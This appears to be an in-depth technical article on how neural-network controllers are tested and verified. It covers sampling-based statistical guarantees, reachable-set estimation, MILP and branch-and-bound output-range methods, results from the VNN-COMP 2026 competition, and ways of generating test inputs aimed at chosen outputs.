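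One of the two ways SAVER can use these distances, called scenario optimisation, takes the largest distance in the sample. If it is zero or negative, the permitted set contains the required share of outputs, at the chosen confidence. If it is positive, it shows how far the set would have to expand for the same guarantee. Because each distance is a single number, the largest is again a tolerance limit, and Wilks's formula requires only a little over half as many samples as the more general formula in SAVER.

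The other way is to estimate the whole distribution of distances, which also gives an estimate of how often outputs leave the set. By the Dvoretzky–Kiefer–Wolfowitz (DKW) inequality, the probability that a distribution estimated from N samples is wrong by more than ε at any point is at most 2e^(−2Nε²). Making ε ten times smaller at the same confidence therefore takes a hundred times as many samples. The table gives the number of samples needed for 99.9 per cent confidence in each of the toolbox's three examples, with ε equal to the permitted failure rate.

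| Example | Required share of outputs in the set | DKW samples | Scenario samples | Wilks's formula |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small ReLU network | 99.9% | 3,800,452 | 12,510 | 6,905 |
| Classifier of handwritten digits | 99% | 38,005 | 1,251 | 688 |
| Taxiing aircraft | 90% | 381 | 126 | 66 |

The last 0.1 per cent of outputs can lie far beyond the rest, as they did for the small ReLU network. Its inputs followed a Cauchy distribution, which often produces extremely large values, and the permitted set was a circle of radius 20,000. The DKW estimate put 99.9 per cent of outputs within 767 of the centre, but the furthest of the 12,510 scenario samples was about 16,200 from it.

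The DKW figure also needs correcting because it permits an error of 0.1 percentage points, so the sample guarantees only that the smaller circle contains 99.8 per cent of outputs. To guarantee 99.9 per cent, the tester would need a smaller ε and so even more samples.

In the closed-loop aircraft example, a neural network estimates a simulated Cessna's position and heading from camera images, and a simple formula turns these estimates into a steering angle. The aircraft starts 5 metres from the centreline, and random noise corrupts every image. After 100 metres, the aircraft should be within 1 metre of the line in at least 90 per cent of runs. Sivaramakrishnan and colleagues ran the simulator 381 times in two hours and found that the aircraft did not meet this requirement. Scenario optimisation gave a limit of 2.25 metres on the distance from the line. The DKW estimate was 1.9 metres, but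 its error can be up to 10 percentage points, so the guarantee covers only 80 per cent of runs.

Although each run in this test has a random input for every pixel of every image, the number of runs needed depends only on the required share and the confidence.

### Bounding the reachable set

A tester may also want to know which states a closed loop can reach, for example to check that a drone cannot hit a wall. Lew and Pavone estimate these states with a method called randUP. It samples the uncertain quantities, such as initial states and disturbances, and simulates the system for each sample. At each time step, it then draws the convex hull of the sampled states, which is the smallest convex shape that contains them. For a single output, the hull is the interval from the smallest sampled value to the largest.

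They proved that this hull converges to the convex hull of the true reachable set as the number of samples grows without limit. The proof requires each open region that overlaps the reachable set to have a positive probability of containing a sampled state. Uniform sampling usually satisfies this condition. A tester who never samples disturbances near the ends of their range may violate it, and then the hull can stay too small however many samples the tester adds.

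With finitely many samples, the hull can be too small even when the condition holds. If the reachable set is a disc, the polygon around the sampled states leaves out slivers along the disc's edge. An obstacle could overlap one of these slivers without touching the polygon. The theorem also gives no rate of convergence. Uniform sampling satisfies its condition in the ten-input example, yet the highest of a million samples is typically only 8.9.

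The hull can also contain states the system cannot reach. If the reachable set curves around an obstacle, for example, the hull may include the obstacle even though the system can never hit it. When the reachable set is convex, every state in the hull is reachable, so if the hull overlaps the unsafe region, a violation exists even if none of the sampled states is unsafe.

### Padding the hull

To allow for the missing slivers, *A Simple and Efficient Sampling-based Algorithm for General Reachability Analysis* extends the hull by a distance ε in every direction. This method, ε-RandUP, comes with a guarantee for a finite number of samples, M. The padded hull contains the whole reachable set with probability at least 1 − δ, where

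δ = D × (1 − Λ)^M

To calculate δ, the tester covers the boundary of the input set with D balls of radius ε/(2L), where L is the Lipschitz constant of the whole simulation. If one sample lands in a given ball with probability at least Λ, then all M samples miss that ball with probability at most (1 − Λ)^M. The chance that any of the D balls stays empty is therefore at most δ = D(1 − Λ)^M. If none is empty, every point on the boundary has a sample within ε/L of it, and their outputs differ by at most ε.

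The paper applies this to a small ReLU controller with two state variables. The initial states form a square with sides of 0.5, and ε is 0.02. Assuming L = 1, the formula gives D = 101 and Λ = 0.01, so 1,376 samples on the edge of the square reduce δ to one in 10,000.

The value L = 1 is the weakest part of this calculation. The paper justifies it by saying that the controller makes the system stable, but a stable system can push two nearby states apart for a few steps before it settles. If L were 2, the number of samples needed would rise to about 2,900. The paper suggests estimating L for a ReLU network from the largest gradient at many random inputs. This is certain to work if every linear piece receives a sample, but random sampling may miss a small, steep piece.

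The bound also assumes that every point on the edge of the reachable set comes from the boundary of the input set. A ReLU network can violate this assumption, because its output may peak at a fold in the interior of the input set. To allow for such peaks, the tester could divide the square of initial states into 36 × 36 cells and require a sample in each. With L = 1, this takes about 21,000 samples, 15 times as many as before. The number of cells grows exponentially with the number of input dimensions.

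In *Estimating the Convex Hull of the Image of a Set*, Lew, Bonalli and colleagues (2023) rule out interior peaks by assuming that small changes to any input can move the output in any direction. They also assume that the simulation has no folds and that the input set has a smooth boundary. The error of the hull is then proportional to the square of the distance between neighbouring samples. ReLU networks do not satisfy these assumptions, because their gradients jump at folds.

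In the tests with the small controller, the hull method was faster and more accurate than ReachLP, a formal method whose bounds grew looser with each simulated step. The sampled hull did not have this problem. But the ReachLP bounds always contain the reachable set, whereas the ε-RandUP bounds contain it only with high probability, and only if L is correct.

### Probabilistic and worst-case guarantees

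A worst-case guarantee covers every permitted input, including those that almost never occur. A probabilistic guarantee may allow a small share of inputs to violate the specification, and it may also carry a small risk that the sample was misleading. The guarantees from Wilks's limits, ε-ProVe and SAVER do both. The guarantee for ε-RandUP covers every input but still carries the risk of a misleading sample.

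Formal verification can also bound the probability of a violation without any sampling risk. *Probabilistic Verification of Neural Networks via Efficient Probabilistic Hull Generation* (2026) divides the input space into boxes and uses the verification tool CROWN to prove that some contain only safe inputs and others only unsafe inputs. The total probability of the unsafe boxes is a lower bound on the probability of a violation, and adding the probability of the undecided boxes gives an upper bound. Both bounds are certain for the chosen input distribution, but the method needs the network's weights, whereas random sampling needs only its outputs.

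A tester who accepts some risk can get a tighter bound, as a 2025 paper by Marzari and colleagues shows with a small two-input network. The network's true minimum output is −33, and CROWN proves that the output never falls below −42. When they replaced some of CROWN's internal bounds with estimates from 10,000 random samples, the lower bound rose to −34.4, but it holds only with 99 per cent confidence and for at least 99.9 per cent of inputs. If the specification required outputs above −40, CROWN's bound would be too loose to show that the network complies, while the sampled bound would correctly suggest that violations are rare or absent.

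### Are failures that are too rare to sample too rare to matter?

If thousands of random tests find no failure, any remaining failures may seem too rare to matter. Similarly, Marzari and colleagues note that formal verification rejects a whole region of inputs even if the only counterexample is a single isolated point. Every real system fails sometimes, so engineers have to accept some rate of failure.

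Whether a failure is rare in practice depends on how often the controller acts. A controller that makes ten decisions a second makes a million in about 28 hours. If its decisions are independent, a one-in-a-million fault will occur about once every 28 hours in one car, or once every 100 seconds across a fleet of a thousand. A test of 2,995 separate decisions that finds no faults is still compatible with a fault in almost one decision in a thousand, or about one every 100 seconds in a single car.

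Successive decisions are correlated because the state changes little in a tenth of a second, so faults tend to come in groups. If each group lasted two seconds, or 20 decisions, the average gap between groups would be about 23 days instead of 28 hours. A single bad command may also do no harm if the next one corrects it. Sampling whole runs is therefore better than sampling single decisions. If one half-hour trip in a million ends in a failure, a car that drives without stopping will fail about once every 57 years.

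The inputs in real use may also differ from those in the test. In the invented throttle controller, one uniformly random input in 240 violates the limit. On a road that always climbs at 8 per cent, the command exceeds the limit whenever the car is more than 9.33 metres per second below its set speed. If all shortfalls from 0 to 10 are equally likely, one input in 15 violates the limit, which is 16 times the rate for uniformly random inputs.

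Feedback can make the difference larger. On a long, steep hill the car may slow down, which increases the shortfall and moves the system towards the violating corner, where it can stay for many decisions in a row. Uniform sampling draws speed and steepness independently, so it underestimates how often a large shortfall and a steep hill occur together. Sampling whole closed-loop runs on realistic roads would include this effect.

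The probability of a random failure is almost irrelevant when there is an adversary. An attacker who can alter a camera image will search for a change that causes a crash, even if random noise would almost never produce that change. A tester therefore needs a worst-case guarantee, or at least a strong search for counterexamples.

The argument that rare failures do not matter is sound when the tests are whole runs drawn from the conditions of real use, nobody is choosing inputs to cause a failure, and the expected harm is acceptable even at the highest failure rate the tests leave possible. A robot vacuum cleaner that bumps into a chair on fewer than one run in a thousand may well qualify, and 2,995 runs without a failure would be enough to show this with 95 per cent confidence. If a failure could kill someone, the acceptable rate is much lower. Showing with the same confidence that fewer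 than one run in a million fails takes about 3 million runs without a failure. At a minute each, that is 5.7 years of simulation on one computer, although importance sampling, which draws dangerous inputs more often and corrects for this afterwards, can reduce the number.

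## Finding a network's largest and smallest outputs by optimisation

A network's weights define its output as a formula of the input, so a tester who has them can use optimisation software to search for the largest and smallest outputs instead of relying on random inputs to find them. The search covers only the network, not the physical system it controls. If it runs to the end, it gives the tester an input that produces an extreme output and a proof that no permitted input produces a much more extreme one.

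Sherlock, a tool that Dutta and colleagues presented in 2017, uses optimisation to bound a network's outputs. The tester supplies a ReLU network, a bounded set of inputs described by linear inequalities (for example, a box) and a tolerance δ. Sherlock returns an interval that contains every output the network can produce from those inputs and extends at most δ above the true maximum and at most δ below the true minimum.

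### Climbing and checking

Sherlock solves two kinds of optimisation problem. A linear program, or LP, finds the largest value of a linear formula under linear constraints, and computers can solve even big ones quickly. A mixed-integer linear program, or MILP, has the same form, but some of its variables must be whole numbers, which can make it far harder. To find the upper end of the range, Sherlock goes through these steps:

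1. Pick a permitted input and compute its output.
2. Compute the gradient there, and solve an LP to find the highest point on the linear piece that contains the input. Repeat from the new point until the output stops rising.
3. Add δ to the best output so far, and solve a MILP to find out whether any permitted input reaches that level.
4. If one does, the solver returns it. Go back to step 2 and climb from there.
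5. If none does, stop. The level from step 3 is the upper end of the range.

Step 2 can use an LP because each linear piece is defined by linear inequalities. An input belongs to the piece if it keeps the same units active, which gives one inequality per unit. Solving the LP finds the best corner of the piece directly, whereas ordinary gradient methods have to choose a step length. To find the lower end of the range, Sherlock minimises the output instead of maximising it.

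Suppose that δ is 1 and the search on the invented throttle controller starts at s = 4 and h = 2, where the command is 20 per cent. The second unit is inactive and the gradient is (5, 0). The piece contains every input with s + h ≤ 12, so the LP raises s to 10 and the command to 50. Any h from 0 to 2 gives the same command. If the solver returns h = 0, the search stops there, 60 points below the true maximum.

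The MILP then searches for an input that gives a command of at least 51, and might return s = 10, h = 3, where the command is 60. This input lies on the steep piece, and one more LP finds s = 10, h = 8, where the command is 110. A final MILP finds no input that reaches 111. The maximum therefore lies between 110 and 111, and the tester has an input that breaks the 100 per cent limit.

### Writing a ReLU as linear constraints

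The MILP has to describe the whole network, folds included. A ReLU with input a and output y = max(a, 0) is not linear, but four linear constraints describe it exactly with the help of a variable t that must be 0 or 1:

y ≥ a

y ≤ a + M × t

y ≥ 0

y ≤ M × (1 − t)

Here the constant M is an upper bound on |a|. When t = 0, the first two constraints make y equal to a, and the third then requires a ≥ 0, so the unit is active. When t = 1, the last two make y equal to 0, and the first then requires a ≤ 0, so the unit is inactive.

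In the throttle controller, the second unit's input s + h − 12 lies between −12 and 6, so M = 12 is enough. The first unit is always active because s is never negative, so it needs no t. For the final check, the solver searches for permitted values of s, h, y and t with 5s + 10y ≥ 111. None exist, because the command is at most 110 when t = 0 (y ≤ 6) and at most 50 when t = 1 (y = 0).

A network with K undecided units has up to 2^K combinations of zeros and ones, but the solver usually doesn't try them all. It first lets every t take any value between 0 and 1, which turns the MILP into an LP. If even this easier problem has no solution, no combination has one. Otherwise the solver fixes one t at 0 and then at 1, and repeats the process in each case.

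If M is too small, the constraints exclude inputs that the network accepts, and the proof is invalid. If M is far too large, the encoding is still exact, but the LP relaxations become loose and the solver has to examine more combinations. Dutta and colleagues suggest estimating M from the sizes of the weights and the input ranges.

### Why the result is a proof

Sherlock stops only when the MILP has no solution, which means that no permitted input produces an output at or above the final upper end, u. The best input from the last climb produces exactly u − δ, so the true maximum lies between u − δ and u.

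The search must also end, because every successful MILP raises the best output by at least δ. The number of rounds is therefore at most the distance from the first output to the maximum, divided by δ and rounded up. For the throttle controller with δ = 0.001, the tolerance that Dutta and colleagues used, this limit is 90,000 rounds. In practice, the climbing steps cover most of the distance. In their tests on random networks, each type of network took between 2 and 24 rounds on average, though one network took 407.

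The inputs s and h are variables in the MILP, so each improved solution includes the input values that produce it. A tester who only wants a counterexample can therefore stop as soon as an output breaks the limit. Dutta and colleagues did this with a network that classifies handwritten digits. Climbing without the MILP found small changes to the images that made the network classify a 0 as an 8 and a 1 as a 2.

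Output ranges can also prove that a group of changes to an image is harmless. In one test, the pixels in a 5-by-10 block in one corner of an image of a 5 could change in any way. Sherlock proved that the score for 5 always stayed above 9.6 and that no other digit could score more than 5.71, so no such change could alter the network's answer.

### A flat output

The earlier example, the sum of ten inputs, has no folds, so the first LP finds the maximum of 10 by setting every input to 1, a corner that random sampling almost never reaches.

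Now suppose the output is max(0, sum − 9.5). Both the output and its gradient are zero unless the ten inputs add up to more than 9.5. A climb that starts from a random input has no direction to follow, so it stalls at an output of 0. Restarting it a million times would hardly help, because each start is another random sample.

The MILP avoids this difficulty. It uses one binary variable, t, and with δ = 0.001 it requires an output of at least 0.001. Setting t = 1 fails because the output is then 0. With t = 0, the output equals sum − 9.5, so the solver returns an input whose sum is at least 9.501. The gradient there is 1 for every input, so the next LP moves to the corner, where the output is 0.5. A final MILP finds no output of 0.501 or more.

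### What Sherlock could solve in 2017

The 500-neuron controller mentioned earlier, for which Sherlock computed an output range of −2.688 to 3.003, has one layer of 300 neurons and one of 200. Dutta and colleagues trained it to imitate a controller that plans ahead using a model of the system. The search also finds an actual state for which the command is above 3.001.

Random networks were much harder. Dutta and colleagues generated 100 networks of each type and gave Sherlock 20 minutes on each. For networks with 10 inputs and 250 neurons in five layers, it solved 99 of the 100 when 5 per cent of the possible connections were present, 8 when 20 per cent were present, and none when 50 per cent were present.

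Yet Sherlock found the range of a trained network with 1,500 neurons in under ten minutes on a laptop. That network had learned a known function of only two inputs, so far fewer on-off patterns can actually occur, which probably explains much of the difference. The number of neurons alone is therefore a poor guide to how long the search will take.

### Attack, bound and split

Newer tools usually answer a yes-or-no question, such as whether the command can exceed 100 per cent. A tester can still get a range from them by repeating the question with different limits, halving the interval each time. Dutta and colleagues did this with Reluplex, an older solver that they compared with Sherlock.

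For example, suppose a stricter rule for the throttle controller says the command must never exceed 60 + 10h, where h is the slope in per cent. The limit is then 60 per cent on a level road and rises by 10 points for each per cent of slope. The rule holds if the command minus 10h never exceeds 60.

Many tools start with a gradient attack, a search for a counterexample that takes little computation. The usual version, projected gradient descent, takes many small steps along the gradient and moves any input that leaves its permitted range back to the edge. It then restarts from other random points. On the throttle controller, each run ends either at s = 10, h = 0, where the command minus 10h is 50, or on the steep piece, where that difference is at most 30. The attack finds no violation, but this does not prove that none exists.

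The next step is bound propagation, which replaces each undecided ReLU with two straight lines that enclose it. If the ReLU's input a lies between l and u, with l negative and u positive, then

αa ≤ max(a, 0) ≤ u(a − l)/(u − l)

The tool can set α to whichever value between 0 and 1 gives the tightest bound. Because these formulas are linear, the tool can combine them layer by layer into one linear bound on the output. For the second throttle unit, l is −12 and u is 6, so the upper line is (s + h)/3. The command minus 10h is then at most 8.33s − 6.67h. This bound reaches 83.3 at s = 10, h = 0, which is above 60, so it is too loose to prove the rule.

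A failed bound can still supply a useful test input. Li, Song and Li (2026), in *Counterexample Guided Branching via Directional Relaxation Analysis in Complete Neural Network Verification*, read this input directly from the bound by setting each input variable with a positive coefficient to the top of its range and each one with a negative coefficient to the bottom. In this example, that gives s = 10 and h = 0. The real controller's result there is 50, so the apparent violation came only from the straight-line approximation.

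Branch and bound then splits the problem into two cases, according to whether the second unit is active. If it is inactive, the command minus 10h is 5s − 10h, which is at most 50. If it is active, the difference is 15s − 120, which is at most 30. Both bounds are below 60, so the rule holds for every permitted input. If the tool had been unable to decide one case, it would have split that case again on another unit.

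The same method finds the maximum of the flat ten-input output. The straight line above the ReLU is 0.05 × the sum of the inputs, which slopes upwards everywhere, even where the real output is flat. This bound is largest at the corner where every input equals 1, so the method evaluates the real network there first and gets 0.5. The bound at that corner is also 0.5, so no input can give a higher output and no split is necessary.

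Speed is the main advantage over a MILP. Li and colleagues note that LP solvers typically run on ordinary processors, while graphics processors can calculate linear bounds for thousands of subproblems at once. But the number of subproblems depends on which unit the tool splits first. In their example, one unit's input ranges from −2 to 18 and another's from −4 to 4. At the suspected violation, the narrower unit's upper line is 2 above the true ReLU, while the wider unit's is only 1 above. Splitting the narrower unit therefore removes the larger error, even though the wider one looks more uncertain.

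In *Mining Verdict Boundaries for Neural Network Verification*, Ren, Zhang and colleagues (2026) save time by skipping some subproblems. They recorded search trees of 163 to 2,535 subproblems on five image classifiers. Each split usually tightens the bound, so they split several units at once and then search backwards for the point where the proof first succeeds. On 500 problems, this cut the average time by 17 to 30 per cent.

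### The 2026 competition

*The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen et al., 2026) shows how far these methods have come. In the main track, tools tried to prove or find violations of 3,373 properties of 467 networks, with a time limit for each property. The winner, α,β-CROWN, uses bound propagation with branch and bound, and a MILP for some smaller networks. It proved 1,982 properties and found violations of another 1,182, leaving about 6 per cent undecided. Vibecheck, which its developers wrote in two months with the AI programming tool Claude Code, came second with 1,947 proofs and 1,161 violations.

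The largest network was an image classifier with 138 million parameters and about 150,000 inputs, and α,β-CROWN proved all 18 of its properties. Some of these properties allowed only a few pixels to change, so network size is again a poor guide to difficulty. On a set of much smaller image classifiers, chosen by the organisers to include hard cases, the same tool answered only 38 of 60 questions.

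Verification tools can now handle small controllers. One benchmark, ACAS Xu, has 45 networks that advise aircraft how to turn to avoid a collision, each with 5 inputs and 300 neurons. Three tools answered all 186 questions about whether these networks satisfy given properties, proving that the property holds in 139 cases and finding a violation in the other 47, with a limit of about two minutes per question. When researchers first posed these questions, some took days to answer and the runs for others never finished.

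SuperSimple, a deliberately simple entry, shows how much a gradient attack can do without splitting. It runs projected gradient descent, tries bound propagation and then stops. It found 1,007 violations, 85 per cent of the winner's total, but only 544 proofs, 27 per cent of the winner's total. More than half of the violations came from one set of sentence classifiers, where the attack found every violation the winner did. Without that set, it found 66 per cent as many violations as the winner.

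NNV, another entry, begins with a fixed number of simulated inputs and then calculates output sets. The table compares how many violations the three tools found.

| Benchmark | Inputs | α,β-CROWN | SuperSimple | NNV |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Aircraft collision avoidance | 5 | 47 | 38 | 47 |
| Sentence classifiers | 30 | 662 | 662 | 645 |
| CIFAR-100 image classifiers | 3,072 | 33 | 33 | 12 |
| TinyImageNet image classifier | 9,408 | 38 | 35 | 10 |
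| Networks with hidden counterexamples | about 12,000 | 45 | 0 | 0 |

On networks with five inputs, NNV found every known violation, while the gradient attack missed nine. On networks with thousands of inputs, NNV missed most of the violations that the attack found. This fits the earlier argument about the number of inputs, although some of NNV's successes may have come from its set calculations.

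The last row shows the risk of relying on gradients. That benchmark contains planted counterexamples that projected gradient descent has trouble finding, and SuperSimple found none of them. The flat ten-input output is a small example of how this can happen.

Counterexamples are easy to check, and the competition's organisers ran each one through the network. Nobody checked the proofs in the same way, although a bug in a tool can produce a false proof. The organisers hope to require checkable proofs eventually. They found one incorrect result from α,β-CROWN in the main track and 94 from NeuralSAT, which came fourth.

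Rounding can also make the answer unclear when an output lies almost exactly at the limit. On 50 questions about an adaptive cruise control network, α,β-CROWN reported 34 proofs, while Vibecheck and another tool, PyRAT, each reported 17 violations. Since 34 and 17 add up to 51, at least one question must have received both answers. None of the tools lost points, probably because the disputed output fell within the competition's tolerance of 0.0001. An engineer could avoid such disputes by testing against a limit slightly stricter than the required one.

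### Estimates without a certificate

A tester without the weights can still search for extreme outputs, but cannot prove that the search found them. *A Simple Algorithm for Output Range Analysis for Deep Neural Networks* (Rojas, Espinoza and colleagues, 2026) uses simulated annealing, which needs only the network's outputs. To find a minimum, the algorithm proposes a random move from the current input and reflects the move back if it leaves the box of permitted inputs. It always accepts a move that lowers the output. If the output would rise by Δ, it accepts the move with probability e^(−Δ/T), where the "temperature" T falls during the search. The search can therefore climb out of a shallow dip early on and settle into a deep one later.

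Rojas and colleagues prove that the outputs converge to the true minimum as the number of steps grows without limit, but they give no convergence rate for a finite search. They lower the temperature by a constant factor each time, and acknowledge that the classical guarantees rely on much slower cooling. The lowest output found when the search stops is only an inner estimate, since the true minimum may be lower.

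Their experiments do not show how accurate the estimates are. They trained three networks, with two or three inputs each, to imitate functions whose minima they knew, and the search came close to those minima. But the networks did not match the functions exactly. The three-input network was off by 1.4 on average, so its own minimum could differ from the function's minimum of zero. They could have used a MILP or branch and bound to find the network's true minimum for comparison.

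Annealing would also do badly on the flat ten-input output. Every move between two points with zero output has Δ = 0, so the search accepts it and wanders at random. Its steps would land in the violating corner as rarely as random samples do. On the plain sum, where almost every step gives a useful comparison, annealing should do far better than random sampling.

Treating an inner estimate as a proof can give wrong answers. In the competition, an entry called SobolBox samples evenly spread points, improves the best ones with an optimiser and declares a property true if the extremes it found stay within the limits. Its developer describes these answers as high-confidence but unsound. All 20 such answers were right on a benchmark of networks with two inputs, but two were wrong on a benchmark with five inputs. On the sentence classifiers, which have 30 inputs, SobolBox found only 203 of the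 662 violations.

A tester who has the network's weights can instead overestimate the output range, which is safer than underestimating it. *Abstraction based Output Range Analysis for Neural Networks* (Prabhakar and Rahimi Afzal, 2020) does this by merging groups of neurons to make a smaller network whose weights are intervals. Suppose that two neurons feed two others through weights of 7, 8, 10 and 11. Merging each pair leaves a single connection whose weight is the interval from 14 to 22. The bounds are twice the smallest and largest original weights because the merged input neuron replaces two neurons whose contributions were added together.

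The merged network's output range always contains the original network's range, but it can be wider, and the original network may not reach the extremes of the wider range for any input. Prabhakar and Rahimi Afzal tested the method on an ACAS Xu network. The MILP for the full network did not finish, but those for the merged networks did. With the coarsest merging, the upper bound varied by a factor of two depending on which neurons they merged.

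### The worst case is still exponential

The problem is still hard in general, because deciding whether a ReLU network can violate a specification is NP-complete. A fast method for all networks would also quickly solve thousands of other problems that have no known fast method. The networks in one competition benchmark encode one of these problems, logic puzzles with up to 100 true-or-false variables. A network can produce the forbidden output only if its puzzle has a solution.

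In the worst case, each undecided unit doubles the number of combinations, so 250 units would give about 10^75. Most practical problems are far easier, and four tools solved all 100 of the competition's logic puzzles. But nobody can reliably tell in advance whether a new network will be hard. While preparing the set of hard image classifiers, the organisers ran α,β-CROWN on 60,000 questions with a limit of 1,000 seconds each. It ran out of time on 5 per cent of all the questions and 14 per cent of those about one network.

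A search that runs out of time still produces useful results. Sherlock gives the tester the best input it has found so far. Branch and bound will have proved some subproblems safe, so any counterexample must lie in the rest.

### What an output range leaves out

Even an exact output range may be of little use for judging whether the closed loop is safe. For example, a cruise controller that brakes at 3 metres per second squared when the gap ahead is short and accelerates at 2 when it is long has an output range of −3 to 2. A controller that accelerates when the gap is short and brakes when it is long has the same range, but it will drive into the car in front. A wide range is normal for a controller that has to react to different situations. The range also includes outputs for inputs that the closed loop may never reach.

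Prabhakar and Rahimi Afzal use the output range to compute which states the system can reach. The tester finds the range of commands for a set of states, works out where those commands could take the system, and repeats the process from the new states. The result includes every reachable state, but it can quickly grow to include many unreachable ones because the method doesn't track which command belongs to which state.

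Suppose the state x starts between −1 and 1, the command is −0.5x, and the next state is x plus the command. Each step halves the state, so after ten steps it lies within 0.001 of zero. But a calculation that combines any state with any command between −0.5 and 0.5 puts the next state between −1.5 and 1.5. Repeating the calculation for ten steps gives a bound of about 58 in each direction.

A better method is to bound the command by a formula that depends on the state. One of the competition's benchmarks tests whether a network that steers a taxiing aircraft keeps its command within a fixed margin of a linear function of the aircraft's position and heading. Nine tools settled all 60 cases, proving the bound in 59 and finding a violation in one. In the example above, a proof that the command is within 0.01 of −0.5x would guarantee that the state is within 0.021 of zero after ten steps.

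Testers can also include a model of the physical system in the network they test. For another benchmark, the designers trained a small network to imitate a quadrotor's motion and joined it to the controller. The tools had to determine whether the combined system was stable over different ranges of states. Two tools solved all 80 cases, proving stability in 68 and finding violations in 12, and no other tool solved more than nine.

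These proofs apply to the learned model of the quadrotor and don't cover any differences between it and the real aircraft. Many physical systems are modelled only by large simulators that nobody has turned into a network or a set of linear constraints, so testers have to search by running simulations.

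## Generating test inputs from the outputs to be reached

A tester who can only run simulations can still pick a target output, either one that no test has produced or a state in the unsafe region, and search for an input that leads to it. Random inputs mostly produce outputs near the middle of the output set, so aiming at an output directly is one way to reach the edges.

### Filling gaps in a test suite

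Budnik, Gario and colleagues (2021), in *Artificial Intelligence Enabled Output Space Exploration For Guided Test Case Generation*, a patent application from Siemens, start from existing tests and the outputs they produced. Their method has four steps:

1. Train a neural network to imitate the system under test, using tests that engineers have already checked.
2. Choose an output that few or no tests have produced.
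3. Work backward through the network to find an input that should produce this output.
4. Run the real system on that input and compare the result with the network's prediction.

If the two results agree, the input goes into the test suite. If they differ, an expert looks for the reason. Either the system has a fault, or its behaviour is correct and the network has not learned it yet, in which case the engineers retrain the network.

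Step 3 uses the same gradients as training but changes the input instead of the weights. Suppose a network has learned the throttle controller perfectly, and no test has produced a command of 105 per cent. The search starts from an existing test, s = 9 and h = 6, where the command is 75. The gradient there is (15, 10), so the shortest change that should add 30 points raises s to 10.4 and h to 6.9. But s cannot exceed 10, so the command reaches only 99. A second step raises h to 7.5, which brings the command to 105. A search from s = 4 and h = 2 would stall at 50, as it did in the last section. It therefore helps to start from the existing test whose output is closest to the gap.

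The granted patent illustrates the method with the braking distance of a vehicle such as a train. Of about 2,000 existing tests, 888 end within 100 feet and only 16 go beyond 700 feet. The engineers want 250 tests in each of eight ranges of distance. Six ranges fall short by a total of 777 tests, so filling them would take one successful backward search for each missing test. If the existing tests were random draws, getting 250 beyond 700 feet by random sampling would take about 31,000 draws.

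These figures count tests, so they do not show whether the added tests expose more errors. *Guided test case generation through AI enabled output space exploration* (2018), an earlier paper by the same group, demonstrates the approach on an industrial train control system but says only that it "potentially improves" the detection of defects.

The network's predictions are also least reliable in the output gaps the tester wants to fill, because the training data lacks examples there. Many mismatches may therefore be the network's errors, and an expert must spend time on each one. A tester with a precise specification can avoid this by using the network only to suggest inputs and checking the real outputs against the specification.

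*Robot Design With Neural Networks, MILP Solvers and Active Learning* (Narain, Mak and colleagues, 2020) describes CNMA, a method that uses a neural network's errors to improve the search. CNMA trains a ReLU network on a few simulations, then uses a MILP solver to find an input whose predicted output meets the target. If the simulator gives a different output, CNMA adds that result to the training data and repeats the cycle. The network therefore becomes accurate near the target without learning the whole system.

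CNMA was designed for choosing robot dimensions, but a tester could also use it to find inputs that produce a chosen output. In one example, the goal was to find the angle at which an underwater wing produces a scaled force between 0.25 and 0.4. After 22 initial simulations, the network's first candidate was 24.25 degrees, with a predicted force of 0.33, but the simulator returned 0.20. The second candidate also missed the range. The simulation of the third never finished, so CNMA replaced that candidate with a random point. The fifth candidate, 35.21 degrees, gave 0.36.

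Both methods give the tester a concrete input and its real output, but neither can show that a target is unreachable. If a tester asked for a throttle command of 130 per cent, the backward search would end at 110 without showing that 110 is the limit. In CNMA, the MILP may have no solution, but this proves only that the current network cannot produce the target. CNMA then adds random samples and repeats the search until it reaches the maximum number of attempts.

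### Tests whose outputs differ

Another way to cover more of the output set is to choose tests whose outputs differ as much as possible from one another, without specifying target outputs. *Automated Test Suite Generation for Time-Continuous Simulink Models* (Matinnejad, Nejati, Briand and colleagues, 2016) does this for Simulink, a widely used program in which engineers build control systems as block diagrams. Each test's output is a signal over time. The search repeatedly changes the inputs and keeps changes that make the set of output signals more diverse.

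The results depend on how the search measures diversity. A simple measure adds up the distance between two signals over all time steps. By this measure, a throttle that stays at 50 per cent is far from one that stays at 60, but close to one that stays at 50 except for a brief, violent oscillation. An engineer would probably want to see the oscillation, so Matinnejad and colleagues compared the shapes of signals, for example whether they rise, stay constant or jump. This measure revealed more faults than either random testing or an older measure of diversity.

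Every test in such a suite is a real simulation, and the search sets no target outputs, so unreachable targets are not a problem. But the search is not directed towards dangerous outputs, so it may use much of its simulation budget on unusual but harmless signals.

### Why even coverage does not prove safety

A test suite can cover the outputs evenly and still miss a violation. One reason is that the same output may be safe for some inputs and unsafe for others. Under the stricter throttle rule from the last section, which limits the command to 60 + 10h, a command of 90 is allowed on a slope of 8 per cent but forbidden on a level road. If every test that produced 90 was on a steep hill, that part of the output range would look fully tested, even if the controller also commanded 90 on level roads.

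Tests can also fill a range but leave parts of it unexplored. In the braking example, the last range has no upper end, so 250 tests in which the train stops at about 720 feet would fill it. The suite would not show whether the train can take 1,500 feet to stop. To divide the outputs sensibly, the tester would need to know how far they extend, which is often what the tests were meant to find out.

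Covering the outputs evenly becomes impractical when the output is a state with several variables. Dividing each of six variables into ten ranges gives a million combinations at a single moment, and a trajectory has many moments. Most of these combinations may be unreachable, so an empty one does not always mean that a test is missing. When simulations take a lot of computation, it makes more sense to aim for the edges of the output set or the unsafe region itself.

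### Pushing sampled outputs outward

Lew and Pavone's randUP, whose convex hull converges to that of the true reachable set as samples are added, wastes many simulations on states that fall inside the hull of earlier ones. Their second method, robUP!, moves the samples so that their states land further out. Write z for everything the tester can vary in one run, such as the initial state and the disturbances, and x_k(z) for the resulting state at step k. The method measures how far out a run lies by

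D(z) = average over k of (x_k(z) − c_k)ᵀ Q_k (x_k(z) − c_k)

Here c_k is the centre of the hull at step k, and Q_k is the inverse of the covariance matrix of the sampled states. Because of Q_k, a given distance counts for more in a direction where the samples have varied little so far. Each sample then takes a step up the gradient:

z ← Proj(z + η∇D(z))

where η sets the length of the step and Proj moves any value that leaves its permitted range back to the nearest permitted one. The method simulates the moved samples and draws the hull around old and new states together.

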